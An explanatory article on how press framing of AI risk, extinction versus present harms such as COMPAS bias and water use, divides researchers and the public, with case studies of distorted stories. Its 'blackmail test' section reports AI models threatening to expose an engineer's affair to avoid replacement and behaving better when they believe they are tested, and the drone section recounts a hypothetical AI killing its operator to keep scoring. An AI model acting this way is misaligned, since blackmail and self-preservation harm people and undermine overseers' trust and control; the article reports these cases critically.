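# How media framing of AI risk divides researchers and the public

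## Framing, agenda-setting and the two kinds of AI risk

Media framing of AI risk is the way journalists and editors describe the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI): which dangers they put first, whom they hold responsible and what they think people should do. The two dominant concerns are the possibility that AI leads to human extinction and the damage AI already does, such as discrimination in hiring. Journalists often present AI risk as a dispute between two opposed groups, each focused on one of these concerns. Critics suspect that this framing makes researchers and the public more divided.

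The dispute became prominent in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers working on AI risks objected that the letter gave too much weight to speculative dangers and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that the tension predated the letter by several years, and that press attention, further open letters and social media posts then made it much more visible.

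"Popular science media" covers science magazines such as *New Scientist* and *Scientific American*, the science and technology desks of newspapers, and the news and editorial pages of research journals such as *Nature*. Journalists and editors write those journal pages, which are separate from the peer-reviewed papers. Many of their readers are scientists, so one article can reach both the public and the researchers it describes. The term excludes research papers, company announcements and social media posts, though reporters draw on all of them.

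### What a frame does

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. He said that frames define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example was American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters treated certain civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors, and presented American support for the other side as the remedy.

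A hypothetical finding shows how the functions work for AI. Suppose researchers test a system that employers use to rank job applicants. It ranks applicants over fifty below younger ones with the same record. When the researchers add a note that an auditor will read the rankings, the gap disappears. Two reporters cover the test accurately.

| Function | Story about discrimination | Story about loss of control |
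|---|---|---|
| Problem | Older people are missing out on jobs because of a biased ranking | An AI system's behaviour under inspection is no guide to its behaviour at other times |
| Cause | The company trained the system on old hiring decisions and sold it without proper checks | Nobody knows how to train a system so that it behaves the same way unobserved |
| Moral judgement | The company and its customers have treated older workers unfairly | Developers are gambling with everyone's safety by building stronger systems in the same way |
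| Remedy | Regulators should require independent audits and compensation | Governments should hold back stronger systems until researchers can verify their behaviour |

The reporter writing about discrimination may put the auditor's note in the last paragraph or leave it out, and the reporter writing about loss of control may mention age only in passing. Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as what a writer includes, because readers who know one interpretation and little about the alternatives will respond to the one they know.

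A third reporter could telephone one researcher who worries about discrimination and another who worries about loss of control, and write up their disagreement. This two-camp story is an example of what communication researchers call a conflict frame. Both sides get a hearing, but Entman's account of the debate before the Gulf War shows the limits of that kind of balance. American news organisations reported a real argument between two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably to follow. They gave little coverage to negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait because no prominent politician was arguing for it. Similarly, a reporter can be fair to two camps of AI researchers and still leave out everyone who belongs to neither.

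A framing effect is a change in an audience's beliefs or preferences caused by how someone presents an issue. Finding a frame in an article does not establish that the frame had such an effect. Entman stressed that salience depends on the reader's existing ideas as well as on the text. For example, a person with strong views on civil liberties might reject compulsory AIDS testing even when a pollster presents it purely as a public health matter.

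### Same facts or different facts

The best-known framing experiment kept the facts fixed and changed only the wording. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A separate group of 155 saw the same options described in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain programme.

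Saving 200 out of 600 and losing 400 out of 600 are the same result, and the gamble also has an expected value of 200 survivors (one-third of 600). Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by people's tendency to avoid risk when thinking about gains and accept it when thinking about losses, with the wording determining which the students had in mind.

Equivalence framing presents the same information in logically equivalent ways. For example, a reporter covering AI could write "a 5% chance of extinction" or "a 95% chance that humanity survives". Emphasis framing selects different aspects of an issue. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, gives the example of homelessness, which a politician can discuss as a wrong done to children or as a cost to the emergency services. She reports that about nine in ten of the frames in experiments on political communication are emphasis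 frames. Most coverage of AI risk also uses emphasis framing, since an article about biased hiring and an article about extinction contain different facts, not the same facts in different words.

Some scholars think this stretches the term "framing" too far. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) argued in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* that an experiment comparing a message about financial risks with one about social consequences measures the effect of different content, and that almost any persuasion would then count as framing. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar likewise complained that the concept had come to overlap with several others, including agenda-setting. Brugman replies that public figures rarely confine themselves to equivalent wordings, so a theory limited to them would miss most of real politics. She adds that equivalent wordings may not be as equivalent as they look, because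 a speaker who says that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, hints at their own view.

Only the broader sense of framing fits what journalists do when they cover AI risk, but it makes the effects of framing hard to separate from the effects of new information. If people are more worried after reading about extinction, they may simply have learned something from the article.

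### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the influence of coverage on which issues people consider important, as distinct from their opinions on those issues. The founding study, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, examined the 1968 American presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, and asked them what the government should concentrate on. They also coded the political news in the newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts these voters used. The emphasis in the major news items matched the voters' priorities almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 (a perfect match would be 1). McCombs and Shaw quoted an earlier remark by the political scientist Bernard Cohen that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its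 readers what to think about".

This high correlation is easy to over-read. It covers only the main issues of one campaign in one town, and it compares voters as a group with the media as a group, so it does not show whether any particular person followed any particular newspaper. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove that the media influenced voters. They thought media influence was the most likely explanation, because few voters had any other way of observing the campaign and none of the nine outlets came from Chapel Hill, so editors could hardly have been tailoring their news to its residents. Later studies mostly found weaker correlations, though according to McCombs the great majority of such comparisons give 0.5 or better, which is still substantial.

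According to Scheufele and Tewksbury, agenda-setting concerns whether people think about an issue, while framing concerns how they think about it. For example, a year of daily stories about AI might have an agenda-setting effect by leading more people to name AI among the country's main problems, whichever aspect of AI the stories covered. It would be framing if some readers then connected AI with unfair hiring and others with machines that nobody can switch off, because their newspapers had made those connections. They also suspected that mere exposure to a topic might be enough for agenda-setting, while a frame would work only on people who paid attention to the article.

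Framing and agenda-setting are hard to separate in coverage of AI risk. McCombs has argued that framing is a refined form of agenda-setting, in which coverage makes certain aspects of an issue prominent rather than the issue as a whole. The distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to present harms, could fit either description. It is about agenda-setting if extinction and discrimination are separate issues competing for coverage, and about framing if they are two aspects of a single issue called AI. Researchers can test either version, but they have to ask people different questions for each.

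### Two kinds of risk and two communities

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to human extinction. The usual argument starts from what researchers call the control problem, which is that human aims are complicated and nobody knows how to specify them completely for a machine. If a system far more capable than people had a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended, it might resist correction and take resources that people need to live. The term "existential risk" also covers a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of what happens to them. A person's stated probability of extinction or a comparable catastrophe is half-jokingly called p(doom).

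Present harms are damage that AI is already doing, such as discrimination, misinformation, surveillance and job loss. Some studies call them immediate risks. Concern about them doesn't depend on assumptions about what machines will be able to do later. An automated decision can deprive someone of a job or a loan today, and the cause may be an old prejudice the system learned from its training data. Journalists often call these harms "near-term" and extinction "long-term", but Bristow and colleagues consider both labels inaccurate.

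AI safety is the usual name for the research community associated with loss of control and catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues trace its ideas to problems that control theorists described in the mid-twentieth century. Many current members came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, or longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. Much of their work is on technical ways to make a system's goals match human goals, which they call alignment.

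AI ethics usually refers to the community associated with fairness, accountability and present harms. It grew out of critical theory, science and technology studies, and research on algorithmic bias. Its members tend to trace these harms to unequal power and inherited prejudice in society, and to hold companies responsible for what they build.

Neither name describes a clearly defined group, and other disputes divide people along different lines. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. The main moral dispute they identified was over whether to slow AI development or speed it up. Someone could favour slowing it out of concern about extinction, discrimination or both.

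### Sorting, polarization and three divisions

Saying that coverage "divides" people can mean several things, two of which political scientists distinguish as polarization and sorting. Polarization in the standard sense means that "the middle loses to the extremes", as Fiorina writes in *Has the American Public Polarized?* Sorting happens when opinions on separate questions line up into a few opposed groups.

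Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, distinguishes polarization from sorting with an imaginary electorate of 300. The Democrats are 70 liberals and 30 conservatives, the Republicans are 30 liberals and 70 conservatives, and 100 moderates belong to neither party. If every moderate becomes a liberal or a conservative and joins a party, the electorate has polarized but not necessarily sorted, since each party can still have a dissenting wing of 30%. If instead the moderates stay where they are while all the liberals end up as Democrats and all the conservatives as Republicans, the electorate has sorted perfectly without polarizing, because it still has 100 moderates.

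Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) argue in *Partisans without Constraint* that sorting, in which people line up the same way on many divisive issues, polarizes a society even if nobody takes an extreme position on any of them. People who disagree on one question would then have no other question on which they were allies. For AI, the worry is that a person's view of extinction risk would come to predict their views on biased hiring, regulation and AI companies. Bristow and colleagues add that sorting removes "surprising validators", people whose unexpected agreement with the other side helps each group understand the other.

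Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, cites colleagues who find that hostility between American partisans is largely distinct from how far apart they are on the issues. Researchers could likewise come to distrust one another without disagreeing more than before. People can also misjudge how divided they are. Fiorina observes that Americans believe the public has polarized, although its opinions look much as they did in the 1970s. He attributes this belief partly to the media's preference for extreme and uncivil remarks by politicians.

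Coverage of AI risk might contribute to three separate divisions. Researchers could divide among themselves, which would show in whom they trust, cite and work with. The public could divide if concern about AI came to follow party or some other group loyalty. Experts and the public could also move apart, with most people holding views that most researchers reject. These divisions need not occur together, since the public could be nearly unanimous but disagree with the experts, or researchers could quarrel bitterly while hardly anyone else noticed.

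To show that coverage causes any of this, researchers must first show that it has the content critics attribute to it. They can check this with content analysis, the systematic coding of a large set of articles. They must then show that this content changes the people who read it. Survey experiments can test this by giving randomly chosen groups different articles, although reading one article in a survey is a poor substitute for seeing years of headlines. The public can also influence coverage. Scheufele and Tewksbury describe a study by Zhou and Moy in which the public's own framing of an issue had a substantial effect on the news about it.

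Media framing can divide researchers only if they respond to the coverage. They might adopt its labels, or avoid colleagues whom reporters have assigned to the other side. Reporters also rely on researchers for quotations, so a hostile article may record a quarrel that was already under way. Studies of co-authorship can measure homophily, the share of ties in a network that join members of the same group. A high share would show that the two communities keep apart, but they may have done so before any journalist wrote about them.

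## How AI risk stories are simplified: five cases

A story can leave things out and still be accurate, as the two imaginary reporters who covered the biased hiring system could each have been while omitting half of the finding. But sometimes a claim loses so much by the time it reaches the headline that readers get a different claim. This happened with five well-known stories about AI, three about catastrophe or loss of control and two about present harms. These cases are not evidence of how common the problem is, because critics picked them out for being wrong or disputed.

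### "Half of AI researchers"

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, emailed about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 738 of them replied, some only in part, a response rate of 17%.

One question asked respondents to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. A quarter of respondents gave it zero, and 48% gave it at least 10%.

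AI Impacts also asked randomly chosen subsets of respondents one of two narrower questions. It asked 149 people how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. It asked another 162 how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to have that result, and their median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more probable than the outcome from all AI causes, though no individual respondent contradicted themselves because different people answered each question. AI Impacts attributed the gap to chance or to the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

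The 10% figure became famous. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a *New York Times* essay published in the same month as the pause letter, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding an airplane when half of its engineers put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. They wrote that the survey had covered "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of them gave a 10% or greater chance of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

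Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* collected several shorter versions, including one by the physicist Max Tegmark in *Time* that mentioned only extinction. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* dropped the 10% as well, leaving only the claim that half of researchers "believe AI could cause humans to go extinct". Taken literally, that headline probably understates the result, since three-quarters of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability above zero.

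The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found that half of the people who answered the question about losing control was 81 people, and that the figure of 700 referred to the whole survey. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, repeated Mitchell's point in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She added that some of the 81 were students, that organisations worried about extinction had funded AI Impacts, and that the *New York Times* should print a correction. Sundin divided the question's 162 respondents by 4,271 and gave its response rate as 4%.

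Mitchell was right about the 81, but Sundin's 4% is the same kind of mistake as the one he was correcting. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on them that the team showed most questions to only a random fraction of respondents so that it could include more questions. People who never saw a question therefore shouldn't be counted as declining to answer it. A random sample of 162 is also more precise than it sounds, since it can estimate a share of one half to within about eight percentage points either way. That margin does not account for the 83% of researchers who did not reply to the survey, and their absence is a better reason for caution than the sample size.

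AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale in October 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in any of six venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results and was published in a journal in October 2025.

| What respondents gave a probability for (2023) | People answering | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
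|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines that outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

So the small 2022 sample was roughly right. "Half" is still a fair description of the answers about losing control, the wording that produces the highest number. The share was 38% on the question that nearly everyone answered. In the same survey, 68% thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, but headlines about extinction rarely mentioned this.

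Two objections to the survey still apply despite its larger size. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had declined to take part because many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required people to assume a machine that may never exist. The 38% figure does depend on that assumption, but the extinction questions did not include it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face who was not involved in the earlier dispute over the 81, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Its respondents are therefore authors from general AI venues, and fewer of them study present harms for a living.

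A third worry, that frightened researchers were more eager to reply, has weaker support. Grace reports that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. She concedes that the phrase "risk of extinction" can mislead. Respondents were estimating the chance of extinction *or* severe disempowerment, and some wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

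In January 2024 many headlines reduced the new survey to a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* had already warned readers of the earlier survey that a median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster. *Scientific American* simplified in the opposite direction. Its headline stated flatly that the survey exaggerates, while the line underneath said only that it "may have been biased". Figures like the 5% were back in the news when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared prominent people's personal odds.

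A more recent survey has been simplified in the same way, but with the opposite message. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses that they had collected in the summer of 2024. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% of researchers gave an answer about existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, had already presented this result to a wider audience in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

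The question does not support that conclusion, because respondents had to pick one concern even if they had ten. The same reasoning would imply that AI researchers are unconcerned about bias, which 4.5% named, or privacy, which 4.0% named. Even the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 10.6%. Grace and colleagues' respondents were also far more likely to call false information a serious concern (86%) than to expect extinction, yet half of them gave extreme outcomes a chance of 5% or more. The two surveys are compatible, since many researchers do not rule out extinction even though most do not consider it their top concern.

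### The drone that killed its operator

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles but needed a human operator's permission to strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because refusals kept it from earning points. After its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

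According to Verdict, Hamilton told the audience, "We were training it in simulation". The society's conference summary, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, also referred to "one simulated test". The story reached the newspapers on 1 June. The Guardian published *AI-controlled US military drone 'kills' its operator in simulated test* (2023) and told readers just below the headline that no real person had been harmed.

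There had been no simulation either. PolitiFact records that on 2 June the society added a note in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he said, adding that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) shows that *Vice* changed its headline to report that Hamilton "misspoke". SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* found that Serbia's state broadcaster had run the story as fact on the day of the correction, and that much of the media never passed the clarification on.

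DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023) traces the frenzy to Hamilton's own talk. Careless headline writers were not the main problem, since reporters quoted him correctly, but they lacked a second source. The correction removes a piece of evidence without refuting the underlying argument that a system pursuing a score may raise it in ways its designers never wanted. A thought experiment can explain that problem but cannot show that a military drone has it.

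### The blackmail test

Reports in May 2025 that an AI system had blackmailed an engineer were based on a real experiment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described it in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model. Testers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They then gave it access to invented emails. Some revealed that the company was about to replace the model with a newer one, and others that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair.

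Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84% of trials even when the emails implied that the newer system shared its values. Anthropic said its testers had designed the scenario to leave only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with decision-makers.

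*TechCrunch* reported the result under the headline "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC used "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both articles explained further down that the company was fictional. Someone who read only the headlines could reasonably have concluded that engineers had tried to switch off a working system and that it had threatened one of them. The headlines also presented behaviour in one tightly constructed situation as a general habit.

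Anthropic had published the missing conditions on the first day, so a better experiment was more useful than a correction. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) reported one a month later in *Agentic Misalignment*, testing 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Models from every developer sometimes chose harmful acts when these were the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. Direct instructions not to do so reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. This is evidence that the result was not specific to Claude, and that a model can choose blackmail without anyone asking it to.

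The experiments don't show how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues said at the time that they knew of no such case in a real deployment, and they acknowledged that placing the affair and the replacement side by side may have nudged the models towards connecting them. It is also unclear how the models interpreted the situation. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it stated that it believed the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. Some readers find this difference reassuring because the model may partly have been playing a role, while others find it more worrying because it suggests that models behave better when they think someone is checking.

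### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

Stories about present harms lose information in similar ways. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial program that courts used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. They obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked records for new offences over the next two years.

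COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. It made the opposite error more often with white defendants, rating 47.7% of those who reoffended as lower risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants who reoffended. ProPublica described the software as "biased against blacks" in the line beneath its headline.

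Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants rated higher-risk reoffended at similar rates. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with that rating reoffended. Statisticians call a score equally calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group.

Both calculations were correct. ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had received a high score, while Northpointe counted how many of the people with a high score reoffended. To see why the two standards conflict, suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B will reoffend, and that a score is equally calibrated for both groups.

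| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| High score, reoffend | 45 | 30 |
| High score, do not reoffend | 30 | 20 |
| Low score, reoffend | 5 | 10 |
| Low score, do not reoffend | 20 | 40 |
| Calibration: high scorers who reoffend | 45 of 75 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Calibration: low scorers who reoffend | 5 of 25 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Error: non-reoffenders with a high score | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
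| Error: reoffenders with a low score | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

A high score means a 60% chance of reoffending in either group, but among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are nearly twice as likely to receive one as those in group B. Equalising the error rates would break this calibration, because a high score would then mean a different chance of reoffending in each group. If the score were wrong for 20% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders in each group, 40 of the 50 high scorers in group A would reoffend (80%), compared with 32 of the 44 in group B (73%).

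Chouldechova (2017) expressed the conflict as an equation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of its high scorers who reoffend, *m* the share of its reoffenders whom the score misses, and *f* the share of its non-reoffenders who get a high score. Then

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

Suppose two groups reoffend at different rates, but the share of high-rated people who reoffend is the same in both. The false positive and false negative rates can't then both be equal across the groups, unless the score never gives a high rating to someone who won't reoffend. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some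 conflict between these measures of fairness was unavoidable.

Calling COMPAS "biased" obscured the choice between these standards. Retellings that say COMPAS made twice as many mistakes about Black defendants obscure even more, because it was right about roughly 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white ones. Angwin and Larson reported the mathematical conflict themselves in December 2016. Three years later, the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45% but barely changed the error rates.

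COMPAS may still be unfair even if its scores are equally calibrated across groups, because they can put more innocent people from one group at risk of detention. A court may decide that this is the unfairness that matters. The records count arrests and charges, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups comes from policing.

### The bottle of water

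In *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT consumed a 500-millilitre bottle of water for roughly 20 to 50 questions and answers, or 10 to 25 millilitres per exchange, depending on when and where it ran. A later version estimated one bottle for 10 to 50 medium-length responses, counting both the water evaporated to cool data centres and the water used to generate their electricity. They modelled GPT-3 because OpenAI had not published measurements.

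Popular retellings often say that a single question uses a bottle of water. The *Washington Post* gave that idea better support in September 2024 with an article headed "A bottle of water per email". Its reporters worked with researchers at the University of California, Riverside, where Li and colleagues were based, and estimated that GPT-4 uses 519 millilitres to write a 100-word email. People who cite the 2023 paper for this figure are citing the wrong work, because the figure is a separate estimate for a larger model under different assumptions.

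The figures companies have published since 2025 are mostly far lower. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said an average ChatGPT query used about 0.32 millilitres of water, but he didn't explain how the company had calculated this. In August Google reported 0.26 millilitres for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant and published its method. At that rate a bottle would last for about 1,900 prompts. The French company Mistral, however, used a life-cycle analysis and reported 45 millilitres for a response of about a page.

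These numbers do not measure the same thing. Google counted the water that cools its data centres but not the water used to generate their electricity, an omission that Shaolei Ren, one of Li's co-authors, criticised. A median is also a poor guide to unusually long tasks. The companies' figures make it very hard to defend the claim that every ordinary query uses a bottle of water, but they do not show whether a particular data centre strains a dry town's water supply, which depends on the centre's total use and the local climate.

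### What gets lost

Three kinds of changes cause most of the distortion in these stories. The simplest is leaving out a condition. Reports of Claude's blackmail left out that the scenario gave it no other way to avoid being replaced, and reports that 3% of researchers named existential risk left out that they were asked to name only one thing. Without the condition, each claim sounds like a general truth about AI systems or researchers.

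A missing denominator is harder to notice because the number itself may be correct. "Half" was half of the 162 people who answered one question, and the bottle of water was for dozens of exchanges. In the COMPAS dispute, 44.9% and 63% can both describe the same Black defendants, and readers cannot tell what the two sides disagree about unless they know which people each percentage is based on.

Reporters and their sources can also present a hypothetical scenario as a real event. Hamilton's thought experiment was reported as a simulation that had taken place, and some readers took Anthropic's fictional engineer for a real victim. In a milder case, coverage of AI's water use presented a modelled estimate for one system as a measured fact about every chatbot.

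Simplification distorts stories about both kinds of risk, and it does not always make a risk look bigger. Dropping "most" made researchers seem less worried about extinction than the survey could show, and dropping "or severe disempowerment" made them seem more certain of what they feared. Critics made the same mistakes while correcting others. Sundin, for example, counted thousands of people who had never seen a question as having failed to answer it.

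## The view that doomsday coverage draws attention from present harms

Some critics object even to accurate stories about extinction. They argue that these stories take up attention that people would otherwise give to the damage AI is already doing, and that AI companies benefit. The argument has four premises:

1. Journalists favour stories about extinction over stories about present harms.
2. The public, lawmakers and research funders have limited attention and money to give to AI.
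3. Whatever they give to extinction risk therefore comes at the expense of present harms.
4. This suits AI companies, which are responsible for many of those harms.

In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* (2024), the bioethicist Nancy Jecker suggested that outlets looking for clicks are drawn to distant disasters, and that technology leaders with money at stake know that fear of such disasters can draw attention from present harms. Her main concern was "what's not being said and where the spotlight isn't". She added that most people in the industry need not worry that a sexist or ableist algorithm will deny them a job or a loan.

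The science writer Philip Ball (2026) offers a commercial explanation for the first premise in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He writes that claims that AI will destroy or save humanity are "always going to get more clicks and attention" than claims that it is merely a useful tool and a source of slop. This gives reason to expect coverage to skew towards both extremes, but only counting articles can show whether extinction gets more space than present harms.

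The second and third premises are most convincing when applied to people and money. A graduate who goes to work on extinction risk is not available to study biased lending. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that the AI safety community has been better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions, although some of its members deny any imbalance.

It is hard to tell whether coverage of extinction draws attention from present harms. Newspapers have limited space, but an article about extinction might replace one about football rather than one about biased hiring. It might also interest readers who had previously ignored AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found no consistent evidence that people who had just read headlines about extinction were less concerned about present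 harms.

The fourth premise adds a motive, which turns a complaint about journalists into an accusation against the people they quote. The premise is not needed to show that doomsday coverage draws attention from present harms.

### From 2016 to 2023

The argument began as advice to researchers. After helping to organise a series of White House workshops on AI, the technology scholar Kate Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo published *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), a commentary in *Nature*. They pointed out that hospitals and courts were already using AI, although there was no agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people. Meanwhile, they wrote, hypothetical situations had "dominated the public debate". Their complaint covered both the most discussed of these, a machine that takes over the world, and philosophers' puzzles about whom a driverless car should hit.

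One of Crawford and Calo's examples was a program that Chicago's police used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that the program made police more likely to target those people but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for more research of this kind, covering the social history of the data as well as the software. They considered thought experiments valuable but insufficient, and did not accuse companies of encouraging fears of extinction.

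That accusation became common in 2023, when the companies' own leaders began to issue warnings. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of the leading AI companies. Two weeks earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had responded to similar warnings by urging people to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science".

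In June *Nature* made this argument in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared talk of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand" and wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Price (2024) quotes these passages in *Big bang, low bar* and objects that the editors had no grounds for the certainty needed to dismiss so large a risk. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors also worried that such talk pushed nations into a race to build AI, including military AI, and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation.

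The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made the most detailed case in August 2023. Their *Scientific American* article, *AI Causes Real Harm*, listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. They argued that corporate laboratories were using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They cited a meeting with President Biden at which, in their view, companies had hinted at theoretical catastrophes and made voluntary, unenforceable promises.

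Hanna and Bender's argument also depended on a low opinion of the technology. They compared chatbots to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", after the toy that gives stock answers to any question, and said they could not reason. If that were so, extinction risk would deserve no attention. The comparison no longer fits systems that can carry out a long series of actions to break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. But the harms on their list, such as wrongful arrests resulting from facial recognition, can occur whether or not chatbots can reason.

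### What had changed by September 2026

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk were calling for slower development. Three critics of the resulting coverage published essays on 14 September.

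In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an essay for The Intercept, Natasha Lennard (2026) did not guess whether the executives meant what they said. Either way, she argued, talk of extinction was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms. But this opposition also counts against the third premise, since it grew during three years of prominent warnings about extinction.

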